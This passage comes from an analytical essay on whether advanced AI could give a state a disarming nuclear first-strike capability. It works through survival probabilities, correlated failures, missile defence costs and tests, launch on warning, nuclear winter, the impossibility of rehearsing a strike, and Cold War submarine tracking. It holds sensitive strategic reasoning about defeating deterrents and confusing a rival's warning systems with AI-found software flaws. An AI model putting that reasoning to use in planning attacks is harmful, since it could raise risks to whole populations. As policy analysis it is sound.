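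Whether B can respond in time depends on which countermeasure it needs. B can send its trucks out of their garrisons in a day and could probably build decoys in a year or two, but new submarines take more than a decade. A also has to manufacture and deploy whatever its AI designs, and thousands of drones or satellites are hard to keep secret. Suppose A needs four years to field a tracking network and B notices after one. If decoys and tunnels will defeat the network and B can build them in two years, B is ready a year before A, and the disarming capability never exists. If B notices only after three years and needs eleven more to replace its submarines, A has a disarming capability for ten years.

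## Safety from retaliation

An attacker that destroys 99 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons can still have almost no chance of escaping retaliation. In the 300-weapon example, three of B's weapons survive on average, and they could destroy three cities.

### The chance that nothing survives

A leaves B with nothing only if it succeeds against all 300 weapons. If p is the chance of destroying one weapon, and failures are independent,

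chance that none of B's N weapons survives = p^N

For p = 0.99 and N = 300, as in the example, the chance of total success is about 5 percent, and the chance that three or more survive is 58 percent. Increasing p to 0.999 raises the chance of total success to about 74 percent, which still leaves about one chance in four that B can retaliate. For a 99 percent chance of total success, p has to be about 0.99997, or one failure in roughly 30,000 attempts.

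On paper, A can become almost certain of destroying every weapon by aiming more warheads at each one. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, every extra one cuts the target's chance of survival to a tenth of what it was. Three warheads per weapon give a 99.9 percent chance of destroying it. Four give a 99.99 percent chance, and a 97 percent chance of destroying all 300 weapons. Five raise the chance of destroying all 300 above 99 percent, but that takes 1,500 warheads, nearly the whole deployed American arsenal.

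The size of B's force also matters a great deal. This table gives the chance that no weapon survives:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | B has 20 weapons | B has 300 weapons | B has 1,500 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 97% | 86% |
| 0.99997 | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of eliminating each weapon has a good chance of completely disarming a state with 20 weapons, but no realistic chance of completely disarming one with 1,500.

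### Failures that happen together

Sending extra warheads helps only if their failures are independent, and some of the most likely failures aren't. Suppose A finds B's mobile weapons with a single AI tracking method, and there is a 10 percent chance that B has secretly learned to defeat it. If B has, A's warheads will hit decoys and empty ground, however many A sends. A's chance of total success therefore can't exceed 90 percent. If p is 0.99997 when the method works, A's chance of total success in that case is 99 percent, and the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that B learns of the attack in advance, and a 2 percent chance that A's warheads share a serious defect, the maximum falls from 90 to about 84 percent.

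Shared causes of failure can also improve A's odds. Suppose the whole 1 percent failure rate comes from one cause, so that A destroys either everything or nothing. The average number of survivors is still three, because 1 percent of the time all 300 survive. But A's chance of total success is now 99 percent, instead of the 5 percent it would be if each attack failed independently. An estimate of the average number of survivors is therefore of very little use for judging A's safety unless it comes with an account of what would make the attacks fail.

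Submarines also create shared failures, since all the warheads on a boat survive or sink together. Winter-Levy says on 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry up to 200. Suppose B has four submarines at sea with 100 warheads each, and A has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each boat. A destroys 95 percent of the warheads on average, but no single attack can have that result because the warheads are lost 100 at a time. There is an 81 percent chance that A sinks all four boats and a 19 percent chance that at least one survives with its 100 warheads.

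Pimpale thinks an attacker might strike even if it had lost track of one submarine. The submarine gives away its position when it fires its first missile, so the attacker might destroy it from orbit within minutes, after only one or two launches. But the attacker would need suitable weapons already in orbit, and it would still have to stop one or two missiles, each with several warheads, in some other way.

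### Combining a strike with missile defence

A doesn't need to destroy every weapon if it can intercept the ones that survive. If p is 0.99 and A's defences stop 90 percent of the survivors, the chance that a given weapon survives the strike and gets through is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. This protects A as well as a strike with p at 0.999 and no defences would, and it raises the chance that nothing lands on A from 5 to 74 percent. Neither measure would protect A well by itself. On average, three weapons would get through after the strike alone and 30 would get through if the defences faced all 300, compared with 0.3 if A used both.

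This is why people who think a first strike could become feasible usually argue for partial success at both. In Pimpale's account, missile defence intercepts any warheads the rest of the attack misses, so the more warheads the attack destroys, the weaker the defence can be. Pimpale considers a defence against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal implausible, and claims only that one might work against a few dozen surviving warheads.

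Putting several warheads on each missile removes much of this gain. If each surviving missile releases ten warheads, and A stops each warhead with a probability of 0.9, A has only a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten. The chance that nothing lands on A then falls from 74 percent to 14 percent. If one submarine with 100 warheads survives, about ten get through. A would do much better if it could hit the missiles while their engines were still burning, before they released anything, which is much of the appeal of putting interceptors in orbit.

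### What missile defences can do now

The United States has one system for protecting its territory against intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD). It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, which steers into a warhead's path in space and destroys it by collision. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999.

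The tests were easier than a war would be. The testers scripted them and only twice used simulated warheads from missiles of intercontinental range. They never fired several missiles at once. For every successful test, they had chosen a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background.

If each interceptor's real success rate is 55 percent and failures are independent, four interceptors have a 96 percent chance of stopping one warhead. At four per warhead, the whole system could engage 11 warheads and would have a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. The American Physical Society doubts that failures are independent, for the same reason that independence is doubtful in a first strike. If the interceptors share a design flaw, or can't distinguish the warhead from other objects, firing four at each target doesn't help.

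Telling warheads from decoys is the main difficulty. A missile fired from North Korea at the United States coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. There is almost no air there, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. B can make the balloons resemble warheads, or put the warhead inside a balloon. The American Physical Society, drawing on earlier work by Laura Grego, a physicist who co-chaired the study, notes that the objects appear to the kill vehicle's sensor as points about a minute before impact, and that it can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. As of 2021, no GMD test had included realistic decoys. Testers made the decoys they did use much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference.

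The study group looked only at attacks by North Korea, with one missile or ten, and concluded that American defences would probably remain weak against even these for the next 15 years. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the first edition of the study. The Pentagon's testing office says that the full system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the study group also accepts that GMD may have some capability against the simplest attacks. The group's forecast is good evidence about current programmes, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the engineering.

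American policy is now much more ambitious. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered work on a national defence, since renamed Golden Dome, against missiles from all adversaries, including Russia and China. In May he put the cost at $175 billion and promised that it would be operating before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) reports a first allocation of $25 billion.

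Earlier administrations had limited missile defense to stopping attacks by weaker states. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg 2025) attributes the Obama administration's restraint to a belief that neither Russia nor China posed a significant nuclear threat. Both are now building a growing variety of nuclear-capable missiles that can reach the American homeland, according to *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (Peters 2025).

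None of this yet shows what Golden Dome could intercept. *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for a physics meeting in April 2026, still describes GMD as the only existing American system for this purpose, and one that has yet to demonstrate reliable defence against a realistic threat. Israel's Iron Dome, which inspired the name, isn't much of a guide either, because its claimed success rate of 80 to 90 percent is against short-range rockets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* rejects that rate as evidence that the American programme will succeed.

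### Whether AI could make defence cheaper than attack

The usual economic objection to missile defence is that an attacker can always add missiles for less than the defender pays to stop them. Analysts express this as a cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could invert the ratio. In the essay's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor's price could fall to $100,000. A rival still paying $1 million per missile would then spend ten times as much as the defender.

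The longer essay gives more detailed estimates. A GMD interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011, and Pimpale forecasts about $3 million with AI doing most of the intellectual work. For defence from orbit, the proposal is a constellation of 100,000 interceptors weighing about a tonne each:

- Launching them would cost $10 billion, if reusable rockets bring the price down to $100 per kilogram.
- Building them would cost another $10 billion, at $100,000 each.

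The total of $20 billion is small compared with American defence spending of more than $800 billion a year. But half of the estimate depends on cheap rockets, which may arrive with or without advanced AI. The same constellation would cost around $250 to $310 billion at the current launch price of about $1,600 per kilogram and the inflation-adjusted unit cost that American auditors reported for a similar plan in 1988. A superpower could still afford that, but it is much less certain that anyone can build interceptors at these prices. Each of the next American ground-based interceptors will cost more than half a billion dollars, according to the American Physical Society, more than 150 times Pimpale's forecast.

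The standard reply is that B can add decoys. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy points out that a decoy is often much cheaper to add than an interceptor. If B's $1 million missile carries one warhead and 20 convincing balloons, A needs at least 21 interceptors for it. At $100,000 each, they cost $2.1 million, so the defence again costs more than the missile. Winter-Levy expects AI to help sort warheads from decoys, but the software needs reliable data on what B's decoys look like, and B can hide that data or stage misleading missile tests. Pimpale proposes distinguishing decoys from warheads with a laser pulse, which would push a light balloon slightly off course and leave a heavy warhead almost unmoved.

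Interceptors in orbit avoid most decoys by hitting missiles during the first few minutes of flight, but because they circle the Earth, nearly all of them are too far from a given launch to stop it. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping a single solid-fuel North Korean missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000. Allowing 30 seconds for someone to decide whether to fire raises the number for ten missiles to about 36,000. Interceptors in these numbers would still leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

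They also make it possible to test the inverted cost ratio. A needs 1,600 more interceptors for each missile B adds to a simultaneous launch. At Pimpale's price of about $200,000 to build and launch one interceptor, those cost $320 million. If B's missile costs $1 million, A spends 320 times as much as B, even with very cheap interceptors. Real missiles and their silos cost much more than $1 million, which narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

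A first strike changes this calculation. If A can destroy 99 of every 100 missiles that B adds, it has to intercept only one, so its $320 million offsets 100 missiles. The ratio falls to 3.2 to one, before counting the warheads used in the strike. If B's missiles were somewhat more expensive, the ratio would favour A. So cheap interceptors might help a state that strikes first without protecting one that waits to be attacked.

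A submarine that A misses is hard to defend against, because it launches all its missiles from one place. Pimpale calls this the most serious weakness of a constellation of interceptors, but assumes that a submarine fires about one missile a minute. The physicists estimate that other orbiting interceptors take about 200 seconds to replace those used up over an area. At one missile a minute, only three or four missiles would compete for the same interceptors. The defence would lose this advantage if the crew could fire faster.

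A defence like this also takes years to build and, as Pimpale concedes, nobody could disguise it. Pimpale estimates three to five years, while the physicists, who do not assume help from AI, expect a decade or more. B can use that time to add warheads or to develop weapons that avoid the defence.

### Launching early, or without new orders

The example so far assumes that B doesn't launch before A's strike arrives. If B launches on warning, A could face most of the 300 weapons at once, and a defence that stops 90 percent would let about 30 through. Early launch is therefore another shared failure, like a defeated tracking method. If there is a 5 percent chance that B fires in time, A's chance of avoiding retaliation can't exceed 95 percent, however accurate its warheads are, unless its defence can stop the whole force.

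A would therefore try to slow B down. Pimpale doubts that A could take over B's warning systems outright, but suggests that AI could find enough software flaws to confuse them or make B's officers doubt what they see. Pimpale's example is Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that has proved able to find such flaws. A few minutes of doubt might be enough if A's missiles arrive within ten. The tampering could also backfire, because officers who discover it may conclude that an attack has begun.

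Attacks on the wider NC3 system can also delay an order, but again A can't assume that no order will ever get through. The American system has more than 150 component systems, according to Lalwani on 80,000 Hours, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that an attack would disable a command system only temporarily, so A would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He adds that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

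Some states have also arranged for retaliation even if their leaders are killed. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the captain concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to bring about retaliation if the national command was destroyed. Accounts differ on how much of it was automatic.

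These arrangements reduce what A gains from a successful attack on communications. In the first section's example, A had an even chance of cutting off B's launch order, and success meant no retaliation. If B's submarine captains already have instructions, cutting off the order gives A only some hours or days to hunt for the submarines. A is safe only if it finds them all before the captains decide what has happened.

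### Weapons that don't arrive by missile

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state facing such a defence would have a strong incentive to use those means, such as smuggling small devices into the attacker's country before a war or sending underwater vehicles towards its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. On smuggling, Fearon notes that drugs enter countries in huge volumes despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine got drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields there.

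Pimpale considers underwater drones the least credible of the threats after a first strike. Nobody has confirmed that Russia's Poseidon drone works, it threatens only coasts, and A could hunt for it with the network it uses to find submarines. That is a reasonable view of Russia's present force, but Fearon's argument is about what B would do once it saw its missiles becoming useless, and B would have several years' notice while A built its defence.

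Hiding weapons abroad would also be dangerous for B. It would have to trust a few people with a nuclear weapon beyond its direct control, and A might treat the discovery of one device as an act of war. These risks are good reasons for states not to hide weapons abroad now, but they would matter less to a government that expected to lose every other means of retaliation. A could use AI to search its ports and borders, but if it found nothing, it couldn't be sure it hadn't missed a weapon.

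Retaliation doesn't have to be nuclear. Pimpale includes biological weapons among the options a state might turn to if its nuclear deterrent were failing. B could still threaten to use them after a strike destroyed all its nuclear weapons, and the definition of invulnerability covers that threat.

### Other nuclear states

B's allies could also retaliate. NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so Britain and France might respond if China disarmed the United States. Pimpale calls it extremely unclear whether they would, but an attacker would have to assess the risk. If A has a 90 percent chance of escaping retaliation by B, and an independent 90 percent chance that B's ally doesn't fire, its chance of escaping retaliation by both is 81 percent. To disarm the ally as well, A would have to find the ally's submarines at the same time as B's, and they may be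 in a different ocean.

States not allied with B could be dangerous too. If the United States launched a strike to disarm China, Russian leaders would see hundreds of missile launches without knowing where all the missiles were going, and might think that Russia was next. Even if they waited, they would face an American government that had shown it would strike first and had just used much of its arsenal.

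Missile defence can also involve a neighbouring country. The American Physical Society observes that American interceptors would often have to hit North Korean missiles over China, hundreds of kilometres inside the border, to stop them early in flight. Interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia.

### Damage through the climate

A's own attack could also harm it. In 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued in *Nuclear Winter* that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause severe cooling across much of the world. If they are right, even a successful strike might ruin A's harvests. Scientists have disputed the size of the effect since then.

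Alan Robock and Brian Toon, among the best-known defenders of the idea, argue that city fires would lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and it would stay there for years. Using estimates of this kind, Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths, mostly from hunger, and that a war between India and Pakistan, with far fewer weapons, could kill more than two billion people.

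Critics think too little soot would get that high. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson argued in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder than the first studies suggested. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated fires from a war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it. Robock and Toon replied that the simulation used a suburban area with too little to burn. Much of the disagreement is about how much fuel a modern city contains and whether its fires would merge into a firestorm, and nobody can test either at full scale.

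An attack on nuclear forces differs from the wars in most of these studies. Most silos are far from cities and have less around them to burn, but some ports, bomber bases and command posts are close to cities. The smoke would also depend on the number of warheads and their yields. Pimpale thinks that much better accuracy could let an attacker destroy silos with 0.3-kiloton warheads, about a fiftieth the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Fires from such a strike would probably be small, but the effects of a strike with hundreds of ordinary warheads are harder to judge. Any cities burned in retaliation would add to the smoke, so A's climate risk depends partly on the chance that its strike fails.

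The dispute matters to the attacker even while it is unresolved. If A's leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that the more severe estimates are right about their strike, they can put their chance of being safe at no more than 90 percent. A 10 percent chance that a tracking method had been defeated would have the same effect.

### How much damage counts as safe

All these figures depend on what A's leaders are willing to lose. The next table applies three standards to the 300-weapon example, assuming one warhead per weapon and independent failures. In the dispersed cases, 30 of the weapons are on trucks that A has a 50 percent chance of finding.

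| Case | Nothing lands | At most one lands | At most ten land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons at known locations, no defence | 5% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| All weapons at known locations, 90% intercepted | 74% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 30 weapons dispersed, no defence | almost 0% | almost 0% | 1% |
| 30 weapons dispersed, 90% intercepted | 16% | 46% | over 99.9% |

Someone who would accept no lost cities would call the strike in the first row hopeless, while someone who would accept ten would call the same strike, with the same weapons and sensors, nearly certain to work. But if B moves a tenth of its force onto the roads and A has no defence, the chance of meeting even the ten-city standard falls to 1 percent. A 10 percent chance of one large shared failure would also reduce every figure in the table by about a tenth.

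The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead on a major American city could kill a million people, and concludes that missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect. Pimpale argues that how much retaliation an attacker would accept varies. Much depends on whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two", and authoritarian governments and states already at war might accept more than others.

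American strategists have debated a similar question about China. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued against trying to preserve an ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. They expected that China could keep enough survivable weapons to defeat the attempt, so the United States would gain little. They also expected the attempt to worsen relations with China and increase the pressure to escalate early in a crisis.

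Advocates of damage limitation see value in reducing retaliation even if it can't be eliminated. Matthew Kroenig, in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), argues that a war in which the United States loses fewer cities is less terrible, and that a government has a duty to prepare for it. He also thinks that expecting to lose fewer cities helps in bargaining. On this view, the ability to reduce Chinese retaliation from 50 warheads to five is worth having, even though five would cause the worst disaster in American history.

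Part of the disagreement is technical. Glaser and Fetter doubt that the United States could reduce its losses from 50 cities to five against an opponent trying to prevent it. AI could change that if it let the United States improve faster than China could respond. But this wouldn't resolve whether five is low enough, which depends on the alternative to a strike. Reducing the losses from 50 to five saves tens of millions of people if war is already certain. If the alternative is peace, a president who orders the strike loses five cities that were not under attack.

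## The attacker's confidence and the rival's belief

The calculations in the last two sections assumed known success rates. But A's leaders have only estimates from their staff and machines, and B's leaders usually know even less about A's weapons. Each government acts on its own estimate, which may be wrong and very different from the other's.

The two governments also need different levels of certainty before they act. If both put the chance that A could disarm B at 20 percent, A's leaders would almost never consider that high enough to strike. B's leaders would treat a 20 percent chance that their deterrent no longer works as an emergency, and they might start moving missiles the same week. Claims about AI can therefore change the threatened state's behaviour long before the other state would dare to attack.

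### A strike nobody can rehearse

Engineers usually find out how reliable a system is by using it many times. If it has worked n times in a row, in independent and similar trials, the highest failure rate f that fits this record at 95 percent confidence is given by

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

The attacker would need 299 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its strike fails less than 1 percent of the time. If one trial failed, it would need about 470 in total. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

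An attacker can't fully test a disarming first strike, because the test would be the war. In his chapter *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon contrasts a first strike with a national air traffic system. Both are very complex, but controllers handle flights every day and can see how well their methods work, whereas a first strike would be a single event under conditions that have never occurred before.

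A can test the parts separately by firing unarmed missiles at a test range, tracking its own submarines, and trying its malware on a copy of B's command network. It would have to use a copy because, as Winter-Levy explains on 80,000 Hours, a test on the real network might look like the start of an attack. But A can copy only what it knows about B's network, which is probably one of B's best-protected secrets.

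Good test results for each part of a strike don't guarantee that the whole strike would work. If a strike has five stages and each has passed 300 tests without a failure, each stage could still fail 1 percent of the time. All five would then work together only about 95 percent of the time, even if their failures were independent.

The parts of an attack can also interfere with each other. Suppose A tracks B's missile trucks by listening to their radio messages, and has malware that can shut down B's military radio. Each works perfectly in tests. On the night of the attack, A shuts down the radio so that B can't order retaliation, and so loses track of the trucks ten minutes before A's warheads arrive. A careful planner would probably notice this conflict, but a plan with thousands of steps may have others that nobody notices until the steps happen together.

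Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to be confident that its weapons will work. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) points out that a weapon kept completely hidden tends to perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe a similar problem among senior officials. The United States tells very few people about its most sensitive programmes, so even in classified war games some players learn only that a capability exists and have to trust that it will work. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A president considering a first strike might be relying on several of them at once.

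### When the estimate comes from an AI system

Without trials, A's leaders have to rely on models. Suppose an AI system estimates a 99 percent chance that the strike will prevent all retaliation. The leaders also have to consider the chance that the system's model of B is wrong:

leaders' estimate = (chance the model is right × chance of success if it is right) + (chance the model is wrong × chance of success if it is wrong)

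Suppose a model gives a disarming strike a 99 percent chance of working. If the attacker's leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that the model is wrong, and that the strike would then have an even chance of working, their estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89 percent. The risk of retaliation rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent, nearly all of it from doubt about the model.

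A more impressive prediction from the same system hardly helps. This table gives the leaders' estimate for two predictions, again assuming an even chance of success if the model is wrong:

| Chance that the model is wrong | AI system predicts 99% | AI system predicts 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

Reducing the doubt from 20 to 5 percent helps A much more than cutting the predicted failure rate by a factor of 100. The even chance is also a guess. If the model is wrong because B has a missile submarine that A doesn't know about, the chance of preventing all retaliation is zero, and the 89 percent falls to 79.

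Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know where all of China's weapons are, which is partly a question about this doubt. She adds that A can be certain of the locations only if it is equally certain that it has seen through every countermeasure, and that AI can help B design better deceptions. If a system reports 100 percent certainty, the president can't tell from that number whether its designers solved the problem of deception or left it out of the model.

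### Fearon and Geist on the limits of prediction

Fearon thinks debates about AGI easily become a game in which one player can always invent a new capability. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth discussing. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do, or would probably struggle with.

Even a very intelligent AI system can't reliably predict a random choice. Fearon's example is a general who privately flips a coin to decide where to attack. The laws of physics might determine how the coin lands, but the AI system lacks the information to work out the result. B could also randomize where it hides its missile trucks. If the crews of ten trucks each roll a die every evening to choose one of six hiding places, the chance of predicting all ten choices correctly is about one in 60 million, however intelligent the predictor. But randomizing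 doesn't protect the trucks if A can watch them drive to their hiding places.

Fearon argues mainly from complexity and missing information. A first strike has thousands of uncertain steps, and depends on sensors, missiles and people all working as intended. Replacing the people with machines adds hardware and software that can fail. AGI might produce better simulations of a strike, but they would still rest on many assumptions. Without a real test to compare them with, it would be very hard to tell whether they were more accurate or badly misleading.

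Fearon concludes that AGI probably couldn't give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike against a state with well-designed forces. This could be true even if the strike would work, so it is weaker evidence that AI can't produce a disarming capability.

Complexity alone doesn't rule out success at the first attempt. In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. The method worked the first time, although engineers could never test it as a whole on Earth. A's planners could similarly allow for failures, for example by aiming warheads from different submarines at each target. But NASA didn't face an opponent, whereas B is actively hiding much of the information A lacks, perhaps because it expects exactly this kind of attack.

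Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarizes it, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show that AGI can't solve the sensor-fusion problem posed by a splendid first strike, no matter how good its computers are. The problem might be intractable, meaning that even quantum computers would take too long to solve it in practice. Geist and Alvin Moon (2025) discuss such limits more generally, including physical ones, in a working paper they call a preliminary framework.

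A simple tracking problem shows why computation might matter. If A photographs ten identical trucks, and again an hour later, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks across the two sets of pictures. With twenty trucks, there are more than two billion billion. Computers can quickly find the best match between two sets without trying every possibility. With three or more sets, the general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

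This may not stop an attacker, because "hard" here refers to finding the exact answer in the worst cases. A might manage with an approximate answer. It could also photograph the trucks every minute, so that they have less time to mix, or send warheads to both places when it can't tell which is right. But B can use decoys and tunnels to make the problem as close to the worst case as possible. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument, but says he doesn't know if he would go that far.

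The argument from missing information seems stronger than the one from computation. If a real launcher and a decoy look the same to every sensor A has, a faster computer can't distinguish them. A would need a better sensor, and the theory of computation doesn't rule out building one.

### How leaders could come to trust the system

By the time an AI system offers A's leaders an estimate like this, it might have a long record of being right. Suppose they initially see a 20 percent chance that its model is bad, and their staff use aerial photographs to check its claims about where B's trucks are. Suppose also that a good model is right 99 percent of the time and a bad one half the time. After ten correct answers in a row, Bayes' rule reduces the chance that the model is bad from 20 percent to about 0.03 percent. On these assumptions, a few weeks of checking would be enough to remove almost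 all of the leaders' doubt about the model.

But the checks help only if a bad model would fail them. If B keeps its best decoys in storage until a war, the bad model does as well as the good one in peacetime, and even ten thousand correct answers leave the doubt at 20 percent. The system's estimates deserve more trust than an ordinary briefing if events it calls 99 percent likely have happened 99 percent of the time in medicine, weather and finance. But few of those fields have an opponent who studies the system and tries to fool it, so a good record in actual wars would count for more.

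Leaders can also be much more confident than the evidence justifies. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its leaders seem to have expected to take Kyiv within days. AI might make such mistakes more likely. Officials who want a strike could rerun a model with more favorable assumptions until it shows a high enough chance of success. They could also consult three AI systems and present the matching results as confirmation, even though all three used the same faulty intelligence. The impossibility of testing a strike is a good reason to hesitate, but it does little to restrain careless leaders.

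Cyberattacks could make leaders on both sides less confident. Fearon points out that a commander may not know whether an opponent has got into his systems, or whether a failure is sabotage or an ordinary fault. He thinks this uncertainty could be a mild force for peace if both sides face it to a similar degree. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, similarly suggests that constant uncertainty about the nuclear balance could reduce the incentive to strike first, but could also drive arms races and more aggressive spying.

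### Showing a capability or hiding it

Even if A's leaders are confident, B may know nothing about the capability, and telling B about it can make it useless. Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for those that may stop working once an opponent learns about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may not work once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw.

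This leaves A with three options, each with a serious drawback. If A says nothing, it can still use the capability in a war but not as a threat. If A tells B about the capability without proof, B may assume A is bluffing. If A proves the claim, B can start working on a countermeasure.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if someone could duplicate it and if the opponent may struggle to counter it. Their earlier article gives one example of concealing a capability and one of revealing it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so it made sense to keep the programme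 secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and changing the communications would have been expensive for a slow-moving Soviet organization.

By this reasoning, A would usually hide an AI system that finds flaws in B's command software, because B might be able to fix a flaw within days of learning about it. A would have less reason to hide a new way to detect submarines if B's only remedy were a new class of submarine, because A could use the threat until B had built one.

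A may be able to show what it can do without showing how. Suppose A sends B's government the exact positions of its four missile submarines at noon last Tuesday. B knows the positions are right but not whether A has a new sensor, has broken B's codes or has a spy at naval headquarters, so it may spend years fixing the wrong problem. Holmes recommends this kind of partial disclosure but warns that it is hard to judge how much to reveal. The United States seems to have managed it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The technology's general effectiveness was no secret, but Green and Long describe an alleged campaign to feed Soviet intelligence misleading information about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

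### American tracking of Soviet submarines

The American hunt for Soviet missile submarines shows how an attacker can gain confidence and what happens when its secret capability becomes known. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) uses this case to argue that forces many analysts considered safe were much more vulnerable than they thought.

Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so those based in the western Soviet Union had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach targets in the United States. The US Navy listened for them with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of underwater microphones. Sound at a certain depth stays within a layer of water and can travel far without fading much, so SOSUS could detect submarines hundreds of miles away. It couldn't locate them exactly, but it narrowed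 the area that patrol aircraft and American submarines had to search. An American submarine could then quietly follow a Soviet one, sometimes for its entire patrol. In 1970, American submarines collided at least three times with submarines they were following.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The Soviet navy could protect the submarines in these areas, known as bastions, and the water was too shallow for SOSUS to detect them from far away. The United States responded with ships that towed long lines of sonar sensors, temporary networks of microphones, and attempts to follow submarines as they left port. It also allegedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed.

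Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarine force at short notice. He had good reason for some confidence, because every successful pursuit tested one part of an attack against the real opponent, which A couldn't do with a simulation. But doing "something quite serious" is much less than sinking every submarine, and no pursuit could test an attack on all of them at once, together with strikes on Soviet silos and bombers.

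Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any time. Much of the evidence is still secret, and Ross (2015) notes in *Article Review 41* that they often use words such as "likely" and "could" to describe what American intelligence achieved. The case that tracking was good in the 1960s and early 1970s seems strong, but it is less clear how well the navy could find submarines in the bastions.

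American leaders kept their tracking of Soviet submarines secret in the 1960s because they feared that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones if it found out. Moscow then learned of the tracking from a spy ring. Green and Long write that the Soviet Union did build quieter submarines, and that the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. The United States therefore lost part of its military advantage without having chosen to use it as a threat.

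By the 1980s the United States was more open about its intentions. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, write that the strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines in order to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, wrote publicly that the navy would attack all Soviet submarines, including those with ballistic missiles. But the navy first released details of how it had followed missile submarines only in 2000, according to the Submarine Force Museum, and it heavily censored those reports.

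It is hard to say how much American tracking changed Soviet behaviour. Long and Green cite the historian Owen Coté's view that Soviet actions, informed by the spy ring, suggest Moscow took the threat seriously. Holmes agrees that better Western tracking was one reason for the move to the bastions, but adds that the Soviet navy had long preferred a defensive strategy, which longer-range missiles finally made possible. The submarines might therefore have moved closer to home even if Moscow had known nothing about SOSUS.

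An AI breakthrough could be harder to notice than a network of microphones. Winter-Levy points out that if the United States got much better at analysing data it already collects, other states might not know. B could therefore become vulnerable and do nothing about it, because its leaders still think they are safe.

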